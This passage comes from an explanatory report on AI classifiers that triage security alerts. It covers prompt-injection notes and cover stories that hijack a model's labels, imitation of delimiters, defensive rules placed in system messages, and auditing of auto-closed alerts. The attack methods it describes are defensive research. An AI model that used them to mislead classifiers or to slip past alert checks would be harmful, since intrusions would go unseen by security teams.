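Yao and colleagues gave a second language model the articles containing the note claiming certainty. In every pairing of the three models, the second chose the attacker's label on 99% to 100% of the articles where the note had hijacked the first. Two models that each fail almost every time will almost always agree, even if their errors are independent.

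The researchers also asked the same model again, rewording the question and reordering the options. It chose the attacker's label again every time. Combining this check with a confidence gate caught none of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Flash. On GPT-6 Luna, the two wordings gave different labels for 7% of clean articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

Jev was a far better second opinion, because it gave the attacker's label on only 10% to 12% of the articles where a language model had been hijacked. A gate that combined disagreement with low confidence missed 22 of 192 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash, about 12% for each model. Jev disagreed with GPT-6 Luna on 6% of clean articles, again more than the budget allowed. In The Hacker News' example of about 1,230 alerts a day, that rate would mean about 74 reviews, or 12 hours of work at ten minutes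 each.

A second model is therefore useful if it resists the text that misleads the first, and choosing a different vendor doesn't guarantee that. Microsoft's decision model assigned the attacker's label to 74% to 75% of the same articles. An attacker who knew the two models were used together could also write text to mislead both, which Yao and colleagues didn't test.

It is cheaper to call the second model only when the first is uncertain. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Detection to Decision* on 47,611 texts, most of which contained prompt injections. Jev or one of two small classifiers from Meta judged each text first, and GPT-5.5 decided the uncertain cases. To miss no more than 1% of the injections, the combined system had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to GPT-5.5. At that level, it also flagged 41% to 46% of the harmless texts, partly because the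 researchers had set GPT-5.5 to put avoiding misses ahead of almost everything else.

The 91.8% doesn't carry over to a SOC, because 88% of these texts were attacks, but the reason for it might. The first models often missed attacks confidently, so a rule that forwarded only uncertain cases never sent those attacks to GPT-5.5. Jev assigned the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 0.16, and the larger Meta classifier assigned its own misses an average of 0.01. The contrast between ranking and alarms also appears in this study. Jev had an AUROC of 0.87 but caught only 12.5% of the injections at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms.

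### Warnings, rules and where to put them

Yao and colleagues then tried to prevent hijacks instead of detecting them. In one defence, they briefly warned the model that the article was untrusted and that it should not follow instructions in it. In a stronger defence, they put markers (delimiters) around the article and told the model to treat everything between them as data and to disregard any instructions or claims there about the correct topic. The table shows the share of eligible articles hijacked by the note claiming certainty. A dash marks a combination they didn't test.

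| System | No defence | Brief warning | Rules after the question | Rules in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% | 3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | – | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | – | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% | – |

On the language models, the brief warning lowered the plain note's hijack rate by 13 to 22 percentage points but barely affected the rate for the note claiming certainty. The explicit rules worked much better and changed accuracy on clean articles by no more than one point.

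The placement of the rules made a large difference on GPT-6 Luna, the only model on which the researchers compared placements. With the rules after the question, the note still hijacked 33% of the articles, and the confidence gate missed 72% of those hijacks. With the same wording in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, the note hijacked 3%. When the injected text imitated the closing marker so that the note appeared to be outside the article, the attack succeeded 89% of the time with the rules after the question and 4% with them in the system message.

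A likely reason is that models are trained to treat text according to its role. OpenAI's Decisions API treats a system message as coming from the developer. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, describes how attackers exploit this training by making their text look like a trusted part of the conversation. A model may still follow rules in a real system message even when text in the article imitates a boundary. Rules placed after the question don't have the system role, so the model may follow a convincing imitation instead.

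Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A system message also comes before the article, so the order may have helped as well as the role. They also didn't test the markers and the rules separately, so either could account for most of the effect. They tried only three handwritten texts aimed at the markers, on 100 articles each. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label, which is a reason to expect that some better imitation would still succeed.

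### Are decision models easier to protect?

The two decision models were harder to hijack with these notes, but returning only a label and probabilities does not explain why. GPT-6 Luna also answered through an interface that allows only this output, and the note claiming certainty hijacked it every time in the second run. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared this interface, the Decisions API, with an ordinary chat interface to the same model. The attack produced the chosen wrong answer in 88.2% of attempts through the Decisions API, 76.5% through chat and 59.9% through chat with reasoning switched on.

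Resistance to one kind of text is also weak evidence of resistance to others. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) rebuilt 510 cases in which Jev had to choose an agent's next action. Injected text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's action, and adaptive attacks succeeded only 3.5% of the time. But when Yao and colleagues searched for an effective combination of prepared phrases for each system, the resulting attacks succeeded on 78% of news articles against Jev and 95% against Microsoft's model. The studies differed so much in their tasks and in how much freedom attackers had that neither 3.5% nor 78% can be treated as a general success rate for attacks on Jev.

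The models also responded differently to the same defence. With the brief warning, neither note hijacked any article on Microsoft's model, including in 384 tries with the note claiming certainty in the second run. On Jev, the warning reduced hijacks by the note claiming certainty but slightly increased hijacks by the plain note, from 10% to 12%. The requests to both decision models had no system message, so an operator who uses them this way can't move the rules into one.

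### From news articles to security alerts

Yao and colleagues used no security data, and they tested the warning, the rules and the second model only on news. The rules are also easier to apply to news, because a model can safely ignore any claim an article makes about its own topic. In triage, the field containing such a claim may also hold evidence the model needs, and a cover story need not mention a label.

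Other studies are closer to security work but don't settle the question. Birur and colleagues included software vulnerabilities and warnings about exposed passwords among their 16 tasks, with 15 examples of each task. In one example, added text made all seven of their models dismiss a real credential as a test value. Two versions of Jev assigned this wrong answer probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 would have sent both to a person, while a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted both. In Canale's simulated company, the stricter closing rule left an alert open for 6 of the 17 attacks that the small model had otherwise hidden, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. That test used the confidence the model stated in its answer. Canale's fine-tuned models always stated the same confidence, so a gate could not use it to tell which answers to check.

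None of these studies tested a gate calibrated this way on a real SOC's alerts and counted the intrusions it missed. Such a test would need clean alerts, which are harder to identify than clean news articles. Past alerts may contain unnoticed hijacks, and any with low confidence would loosen the gate. Suppose three of the 100 items used to set the threshold are unnoticed hijacks with higher scores than any clean item. The 96th smallest score is then the second-highest clean score, when it should have been about the fifth-highest. People therefore have to check the items before using them to set the threshold, and an audit sample can supply some that are already checked.

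## How much should the model be allowed to decide alone?

Checks for low confidence and comparisons with a second model miss many manipulated labels, so an operator also has to limit the actions a label can trigger. A deterministic policy does this with fixed rules outside the model. These rules set which alerts the model may close and which must go to a person regardless of the label.

How strict the policy needs to be depends on the model's role:

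| The model's role | Result of a wrong "harmless" | Result of a wrong "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an analyst | the analyst may accept the error | the analyst spends time checking it |
| Ranks the queue | the alert waits, perhaps for ever | a harmless alert delays others |
| Closes alerts | nobody reads the alert | an analyst reads a harmless alert |
| Takes action, such as disconnecting a computer | the intruder carries on | an employee loses access |

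Letting the model close alerts is riskier than letting it raise them. An analyst who reads a wrongly raised alert loses perhaps ten minutes and corrects the mistake, but a wrongly closed alert gets no such review because analysts check only the alerts that stay open.

### Advice and ranking

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence on models that advise rather than decide. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center for 14 months and built an assistant there. It looked up evidence with read-only tools and drafted a report for the analyst, who made the decision. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets in the final four months of the study.

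Analysts reused at least part of the text of the assistant's draft on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The assistant marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students on that network often set up. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool that could have provided that information.

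The three most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, based on their own memory of how long manual work took. Banstola and colleagues can't say how many attacks the analysts missed, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and nobody independently rechecked the closed tickets. An earlier study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), has the same gap. It associates adoption of Microsoft's Security Copilot with a 30% shorter time to resolve incidents, but other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of this.

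If the model only advises, a person still has to review every alert. In the example of 1,230 alerts a day, cutting each review from ten minutes to five would leave about 100 hours of work a day.

Ranking keeps every alert open and changes only the order in which people read them. It doesn't require a language model. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Henze, 2026) ranked alerts by risk on eight datasets and reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran a small test of eight general language models on 178 alerts, and they did worse at this kind of task. Several recognised most of the real threats, but all gave high priority to too many alerts. A conventional linear classifier had the best F1 score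 on the simpler question of whether an alert was real.

A ranked queue also has a practical limit, since an alert ranked too low for the team to reach goes unreviewed, just as if it had been closed. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one pipeline found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

### When the model may close any alert

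Canale measured the effect of letting a language model close alerts by itself. In a day and a half of simulated activity, 39 of 73 attacks triggered at least one alert, and the model read every alert. In the table, an "attack alert" is one that showed the model at least one event from an attack, and a "lost case" is a detected attack left with no open alert.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Lost cases |
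|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite, stricter closing rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, severe signals bypass it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, can search for more evidence | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

With either model alone, false alarms fell by about 90%, and the share of open alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%. A SOC that tracked only these figures would think the model was a great success and miss that the share of all attacks with an open alert fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

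The number of wrongly closed alerts doesn't fully measure the damage either, because an attack stays visible as long as one of its alerts is open. When severe signals bypassed Gemini 4, the model closed one more attack alert than before, but three fewer attacks were lost. The stricter rule for flash-lite nearly halved the wrongly closed alerts but reduced the number of lost attacks by only about a third. To count lost attacks, an operator has to know which alerts belong to the same attack.

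An operator who checked the model's answers only for invented evidence and inconsistency would have missed the errors. No answer cited an event that was missing from the evidence, and when Canale repeated the run, flash-lite gave each of the 169 alerts the same verdict as before.

### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found similar losses with a different method. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks, to five AI agent designs. Each agent could search the logs before dismissing or escalating an alert. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

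The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although only a dismissal ended the investigation. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse, and in one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

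Tsegai and colleagues built a system that closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict, and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from attacks.

The debate between agents probably didn't reduce the misses. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent working alone found 50, as many as the full system did. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one.

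The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed policy of always keeping alerts from those two rules open would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the best AI system. Nobody could have known in advance to choose those rules, and on an ordinary network such errors are often harmless. In a second recorded scenario, the system missed one of 20 attack alerts.

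### Rules that decide before the model

Canale's complete pipeline keeps most decisions about attacks away from the model. Rare, severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated container, go straight to analysts. Software combines weaker signals into a risk score for each person, device or service, and passes part of that risk on to connected accounts and machines. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go to analysts without a call to the model. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts, and the software closes one only if the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

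Canale ran this pipeline on three simulations, and then on three fresh ones generated after the design was final.

| | First three simulations | Three fresh simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model's turn | 127 | 128 |
| Reached analysts whatever the model said | 102 | 105 |
| Depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Lost by the model | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
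| False alarms a day with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The fresh simulations are the fairer test. The model lost four of 23 cases, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. It lost 3% of all 128 detected attacks, compared with 31% when Gemini 4 could close any alert.

Only part of this improvement came from the policy. On one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with the earlier detection stage and 67% with the new one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. Because the new stage spreads risk to connected accounts and machines, most attacks produce several alerts. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. When Canale removed the policy and kept the new detection stage, the model lost four attacks and false alarms fell by another 2.5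 a day.

Multiple alerts also helped against an adaptive attacker who wrote cover stories. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model contained text the attacker could write. One of the eight had a single alert, which Gemini 4 had earlier left open but closed when Canale asked again, without any cover story. The attacker tried to hide the other seven, with four rounds of feedback for each, and failed every time. In two of those attempts Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert remained that the attacker couldn't alter. Seven attempts are too few to show that the pipeline is safe, since an attacker with a 35% chance of success each time would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

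### Attacks that the rules themselves miss

Most of the missed attacks never reached the model. The detection stage missed 82 of the 209 attacks in the first three simulations and 88 of the 216 in the fresh ones. The model missed only another four in the fresh simulations.

About four fifths of these misses were attacks of unfamiliar types. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack and left out ten others. In the first three simulations, the pipeline found 113 of the 128 familiar attacks (88%) but only 14 of the 81 unfamiliar ones (17%). The model changed neither figure. It can dismiss an alert, but it can't create one for an attack that no rule detected.

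Unfamiliar attacks may also be the most exposed to the model's mistakes. A policy protects an alert when its signals look severe or its risk score is high, and both depend on what the rules' author expected. In the fresh simulations, unfamiliar types made up 16 of the 128 detected attacks but two of the four that the model lost. These numbers are too small to prove the pattern.

Extra rules can help detect specific kinds of attack. When Canale added checks for unusually large database reads and data transfers, the detection stage found 69% of attacks in the first three simulations, up from 61%, with no additional false alarms. But Canale wrote those checks after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the improvement is weak evidence that they would help detect unfamiliar types.

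The simulated company's records were also ideal, because every system kept logs that the software could link together. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover only one kind of activity, Canale's detection methods produced one useful alert when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

### Workload against missed attacks

Over the four and a half days that Canale scored in the fresh simulations, the model removed 64 false alarms, about 14 a day, and missed four attacks. The operator saved 16 reviews for each missed attack. At the invented prices used earlier, $10 for a review and $100,000 for a missed intrusion, the operator would save $160 for every $100,000 lost.

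But the simulated company, with 200 people, faced about 48 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. If false alarms stayed the same, the savings would equal the losses at about one attack every 13 days, a rate 625 times lower. At these prices, only a company attacked less often than that would save money by letting the model close alerts under this policy. If a missed intrusion cost $1 million, the break-even point would be one attack every 130 days. An operator can repeat the calculation with its own figures, but it needs an estimate of lost cases.

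Delay and model fees hardly affect the result. Gemini 4 took about 7 seconds per alert and cost about $2 for two days, because the earlier stages had reduced some 845,000 events to about 160 questions. A small model on a reserved graphics processor would have cost about $190 for the same two days. Fees matter more when an agent investigates every alert. The system built by Tsegai and colleagues cost about 11 cents per alert. For 450,000 alerts a year, that comes to $49,000, compared with about $95 for a decision model that reads each alert once.

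### Letting the model act

Acting on alerts automatically saves more time than closing them automatically, but its mistakes affect people directly. Canale used the model's verdicts to simulate a system that isolated an account or machine when the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert when the model answered "benign", and sent the rest to a person. It compared this system with a team that reviewed every alert.

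| | People review every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic system was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity, such as an engineer's work during an outage. Raising the required confidence to 95% only reduced these mistakes to 1.3 a day.

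The system could quickly isolate accounts and also close alerts, and attacks were missed because it closed their alerts. An operator can separate these powers. The model could be allowed to isolate a single laptop, which a person can easily reverse, while every alert still goes to an analyst. Wrongly isolating an engineer will draw a complaint, but wrongly closing an alert will not. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm.

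### Alerts that nobody would have read

The best argument for letting the model decide more alone is that many alerts already go unread. The Hacker News cites an example from Intezer in which about 54 real incidents a year begin as alerts of the lowest severity, and a team that reads only high-severity alerts would miss them.

Suppose the model found only half of those incidents and wrongly flagged 1% of all 450,000 alerts. The team would catch 27 more incidents and do up to 4,500 extra reviews, or 750 hours of work. That is about 28 hours for each incident found. Most organisations would gladly spend that long to stop an intrusion, so even a model with mediocre recall is better than leaving the alerts unread.

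This supports letting the model raise alerts from a pile that people ignore, but not letting it close alerts that people now read, where its misses are new losses. In practice, a manager may find the 750 hours by letting the model close medium-severity alerts as well. The gain also depends on the evidence in the alert. A model that reads only "threat quarantined, low severity" can't recognise the infected machines that Intezer found by scanning their memory.

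A model doesn't have to be perfect to take over alerts that analysts now read, because analysts miss attacks too. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an investigating agent that missed 14 of 475 real incidents (2.9%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. It cites a typical detection rate of 85% to 90% for experienced analysts under time pressure. That range comes from general operational data rather than the same cases, so it doesn't show that the agent would beat a SOC's own analysts. An operator could test this by giving the agent and its analysts the same alerts.

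### Automated closing in real operations

The largest published deployment used conventional machine learning, not a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that learned from analysts' past decisions. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%.

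A rate that low can still mean many missed alerts. In the data used to develop the system, analysts had opened investigations for 13.5% of alerts. If the same share applied in live use and the 1.36% refers to those alerts, the system wrongly closed about 5,700. Many may have belonged to attacks with other open alerts, so the number of lost cases could be far smaller. The system also learned to predict whether an analyst would investigate, not whether an attack took place. Two of the three authors worked for Sophos.

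*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that CrowdStrike, another security company, trained on real detections labelled by people. The model was right 82.6% of the time, so only its most certain verdicts are candidates for automatic closing. Having the model write out its reasoning made its label probabilities less useful for choosing those verdicts, so CrowdStrike trained a separate model to estimate from the reasoning whether each verdict was correct. When an untrained model did this job, the system found none of the cases it could safely automate. Canale's policy relies on Gemini 4's self-reported confidence, so a separately trained estimate might improve it, but neither study tested the combination.

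None of these field reports comes from a fully independent evaluator. Sophos and CrowdStrike studied their own systems, and Banstola and colleagues studied an assistant they had built. None of the reports gives figures for how many real threats were missed, so the best figures for what a language model misses when it closes alerts alone still come from one author's simulations.

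## How can failures be found when nobody reads the outputs?

An operator can find these failures by having people check a random sample of closed items, sending known attacks through the live pipeline, and comparing the model's labels with evidence from other sources. These checks supply feedback the pipeline otherwise lacks, because nobody complains about a wrongly closed item as they might about a wrongly flagged one.

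Closing more alerts shortens the queue even if some of them are real attacks, so a pipeline can appear to improve while it misses more attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of how SOC staff view language models, found that their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that an over-trusted model misses. Many still wanted to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure.

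### How many closed alerts to check

An audit sample is a set of randomly chosen items that people label to estimate the classifier's error rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a missed attack. The chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 checks and 63% for 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes per check.

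If the checks find nothing, the team can still calculate how high the miss rate might be. With a miss rate of p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of closed alerts are missed attacks.

A small share of closed alerts can be a large share of attacks. If the organisation with 450,000 alerts a year closes nine tenths of them automatically, and 1 in 1,000 of those is a real attack, it misses 405 attack alerts a year. If each came from a different incident, that would be 7.5% of the roughly 5,400 real incidents implied by Intezer's figures. An audit report should therefore give the estimated number of missed attacks as well as the error rate. When reviewers find a missed alert, they should also check whether the same attack had another alert that stayed open.

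The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only 80%, 3,000 checks that find no attack count as 2,400, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

### Checking riskier alerts more often

A team can check fewer alerts by sampling some groups more heavily than others and correcting for this in its estimate. Each missed attack in the sample counts as 1/π, where π is the chance of that alert being sampled. If the team samples a quarter of a group, each miss it finds there counts as four.

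Suppose 10,000 closed alerts contain ten missed attacks. Eight are among the 1,000 alerts that concern important servers or administrators' accounts, and two are among the other 9,000. The team has time for 600 checks. The table compares three ways to divide those checks.

| | Same rate everywhere | Moderate focus on risk | Heavy focus on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks among the 1,000 riskier alerts | 60 | 240 | 500 |
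| Checks among the other 9,000 | 540 | 360 | 100 |
| Chance of finding at least one miss | 46% | 90% | over 99% |
| Standard error of the estimated total (true total: 10) | 12.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |

The heavy focus is best for finding a miss but worst for estimating the total, because a single miss found among the other 9,000 alerts would count as 90. The moderate focus does well on both. Sampling at the same rate everywhere would take about 1,200 checks to estimate the total as precisely as the moderate focus does. The moderate focus uses a standard rule that makes the number of checks in each group proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is its miss rate. The team has to guess p at first and can adjust the split as results come in.

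Every closed alert needs some chance of being selected, or the estimate leaves out part of the pipeline. It also helps to define the groups by facts that an outsider can't easily change, such as which server an alert concerns. If the team grouped alerts by the model's confidence instead, a cover story that made the model confidently wrong could put the alert in the group that people rarely check, just as it could get the alert past a confidence gate.

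### Why daily totals hide small failures

Many teams watch a chart of how many items the classifier flags each day. If the classifier labels 10,000 items a day and flags 1%, the average is 100 flags and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Totals between 80 and 120 are normal, so nobody would notice if an attacker suppressed five flags. Even if five went missing every day, it would take 36 days for the fall in the average to reach three standard errors.

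Real totals vary more than this because alerts come in bursts and working patterns change. In one of Canale's tests, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised false alarms from 30 to 35 a day.

Charts for smaller groups are more sensitive. Suppose the five missing flags all come from one detection rule that normally leads to six flags a day. That rule would produce one flag or none by chance on fewer than 2% of days. A SOC with 50 such rules would see a chance fall like this almost every day, so it could wait for two low days in a row on the same rule, which should happen by chance only about once in two months across all 50 rules.

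The choice of measure also matters, because AUROC can stay high while false alarms increase. Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of files and followed it for another eleven. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. Canale recommends monitoring how often files cross the threshold, which needs no labels.

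Some failures don't change the number of false alarms. When Canale removed the tables that link people, devices and services, the share of attacks that Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left visible fell from 30% to 21%, while false alarms stayed the same. In another test, removing the logs of running programs cut one pipeline's recall from 72% to 28%, but removing a different group of logs, which made up 14% of all events, had no measurable effect. Total volume is a poor guide to what the classifier has lost, so the operator needs a separate chart for each log source.

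The share of lookups that return nothing is another useful measure. In Tsegai and colleagues' comparison, the five agent designs that missed many attacks each received at least one empty result in 97 to 208 of their 225 attack investigations. The researchers' own, more careful system received one in only ten. Charting this share could reveal a broken connection to a log store before anyone found a missed attack.

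### Refusals, errors and unusual lengths

Refusals and errors are easier to monitor than flags because they are rare. If a pipeline normally has two refusals a day, eight or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 900. But a targeted attack may succeed with only one refusal, so the pipeline should also keep open any alert whose processing ends in a refusal or error. Banstola and colleagues built a simple version of this into their assistant, which stops any investigation that exceeds its time limit and reports it as failed.

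The operator should count refusals, unreadable answers, time-outs and service errors separately, since they have different causes. A rise in refusals may mean that someone is sending forbidden text or that the vendor has changed a guardrail. A rise in unreadable answers after a software update is more likely to come from a bug.

A pipeline needs two checks on length. The first compares the original item with the text that reached the model and keeps the alert open if the pipeline cut anything off. The second compares each field's length with the usual length for that field. It would have caught the overlong account name in LevelBlue's demonstration without interpreting the words. But cover stories can be short, so a normal length is not evidence that a field's contents are true.

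### Sending known attacks through the pipeline

A seeded test is a known case that the operator inserts into the live pipeline to check that it is still caught. A prepared alert inserted just before the model tests only the model and the steps after it. Running a harmless imitation of an attack on a test machine also tests the log collection and the detection rules. Imitating an attack takes more work but covers more failures, and most of the attacks that Canale's complete pipeline missed had never reached the model.

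Suppose a SOC inserts 100 attacks and the pipeline misses ten. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 5.5% to 17.4%. If the pipeline misses 20 of 100 different attacks the next month, the miss rate has risen by ten percentage points, with a standard error of five points, so the doubling is barely distinguishable from chance.

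Repeating the same 100 cases makes a change much easier to detect. If ten cases switch from caught to missed and none switch the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten random switches, each equally likely in either direction, would all go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. Canale suggests running simulated attacks this way every night. In a trial on a newly generated simulation, every main measure stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value. This suggests the test wouldn't cause constant false alarms, but gives little indication of how small a fault it could detect.

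Seeded tests measure recall only on the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. A team that tested Canale's pipeline only with the attack types used to tune its rules would report 88% recall, even though the pipeline found only 61% of all attacks. Adding attack types that weren't used for tuning gives a more realistic figure, but the test still omits any that nobody has thought of.

The list that identifies the test cases has to stay out of the text the model reads, or the model could learn to recognise them. The pipeline must also exclude test cases from training data and incident counts, and prevent automatic responses from disconnecting a real machine because of a test.

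### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have long used seeded tests on baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately tells them whether the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* says the tests also give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare.

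*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether airport screeners' scores on inserted images reflect how well they find real prohibited items. The study analysed about 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

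The scores on inserted images were still too high. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the inserted images, some of which were probably unrealistic and easy to spot. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of inserted images will not find 90% of real threats. The same is likely to be true of seeded attacks in a security operations centre, so they are more useful for showing whether a pipeline has got worse than for estimating how many real attacks it catches.

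Scores also rose during the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones. A minimally reliable ranking required about 100 images per screener at first and 189 by the end. These numbers apply to comparing people, so a SOC with one classifier should instead plan its tests from the width of the interval.

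Covert tests were still needed because they also cover bag searches and pat-downs. The closest equivalent for a SOC is an unannounced exercise in which hired testers attack the organisation and later compare their notes with its alerts.

The airport research also suggests that people who audit closed alerts may miss attacks because attacks are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Attacks may make up far less than 2% of an audit queue.

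Adding known attacks to the audit queue may help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones and mixed in extra trials with known targets. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of rare targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, where students searched for two letters, those who saw only one of them in the extra trials became no better at finding the other. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading alerts, but the result suggests that the known attacks should be varied, since repeating one attack might mainly teach reviewers to look for that attack. Adding known attacks would also make it possible to measure what share of attacks reviewers recognise.

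### Comparing labels with other evidence

An independent detector can reveal misses that a seeded test would not include. Suppose a SOC also scans the memory of randomly chosen computers and confirms 50 infections. If the model left an alert open for 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%. If it left alerts open for 80 real attacks in total, the estimated number of attacks is 80/0.8 = 100. The model therefore missed an estimated 20 attacks, of which the scans found ten and neither method found the other ten.

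This estimate assumes that the two methods miss attacks independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the true total is higher. All five agent designs compared by Tsegai and colleagues missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts, so comparing their verdicts would have revealed none of these. The researchers' more thorough system kept 23 of the 26 alerts open. A comparison is most useful when the second detector reads different evidence, such as a computer's memory instead of the same log text.

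Confirmed incidents take longer to appear but can include attacks that nobody anticipated. After each one, the team should list every earlier alert about the affected machines and accounts, then check which ones the model closed and which stayed open. Customer reports, disputed payments and stolen data offered for sale can prompt the same search.

These findings are incomplete because some intrusions never come to light. They also make recent months look better than older ones, because there has been less time to discover the misses. If a SOC learns of half its missed intrusions within six months, a month with two known misses six months later probably had about four. The team should therefore assign each miss to the month when the model closed the alert, and compare months by the misses found within the same length of time.

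### Rerunning old cases after a change

Any change to the model, prompt, list of answers or threshold can alter labels. For example, a prompt edit meant to reduce false alarms about remote logins may also affect alerts about stolen passwords. Before switching, the operator should compare the old and new labels, which can also reveal a poisoned model.

The old version may label the same input differently from one run to the next. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 sometimes changed its verdict even with its randomness setting at zero. The team should run the old version twice on the same inputs. If 2% of the labels change between those runs, a new version that also changes 2% may be no different from the old one, but one that changes 6% probably is different.

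A vendor may change a hosted model or its guardrails without changing the model's name. Operators can detect this by rerunning a small set of stored cases every night. The operator has to store the context along with each alert, because a list of suspicious addresses or a person's job may have changed since. Banstola and colleagues had their assistant save a screenshot of each lookup page, so analysts could see the evidence as it was at the time.

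### What to record for each decision

Most of these checks depend on records the pipeline must make when it labels an item, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them months later.

| Record | What it helps the operator determine |
|---|---|
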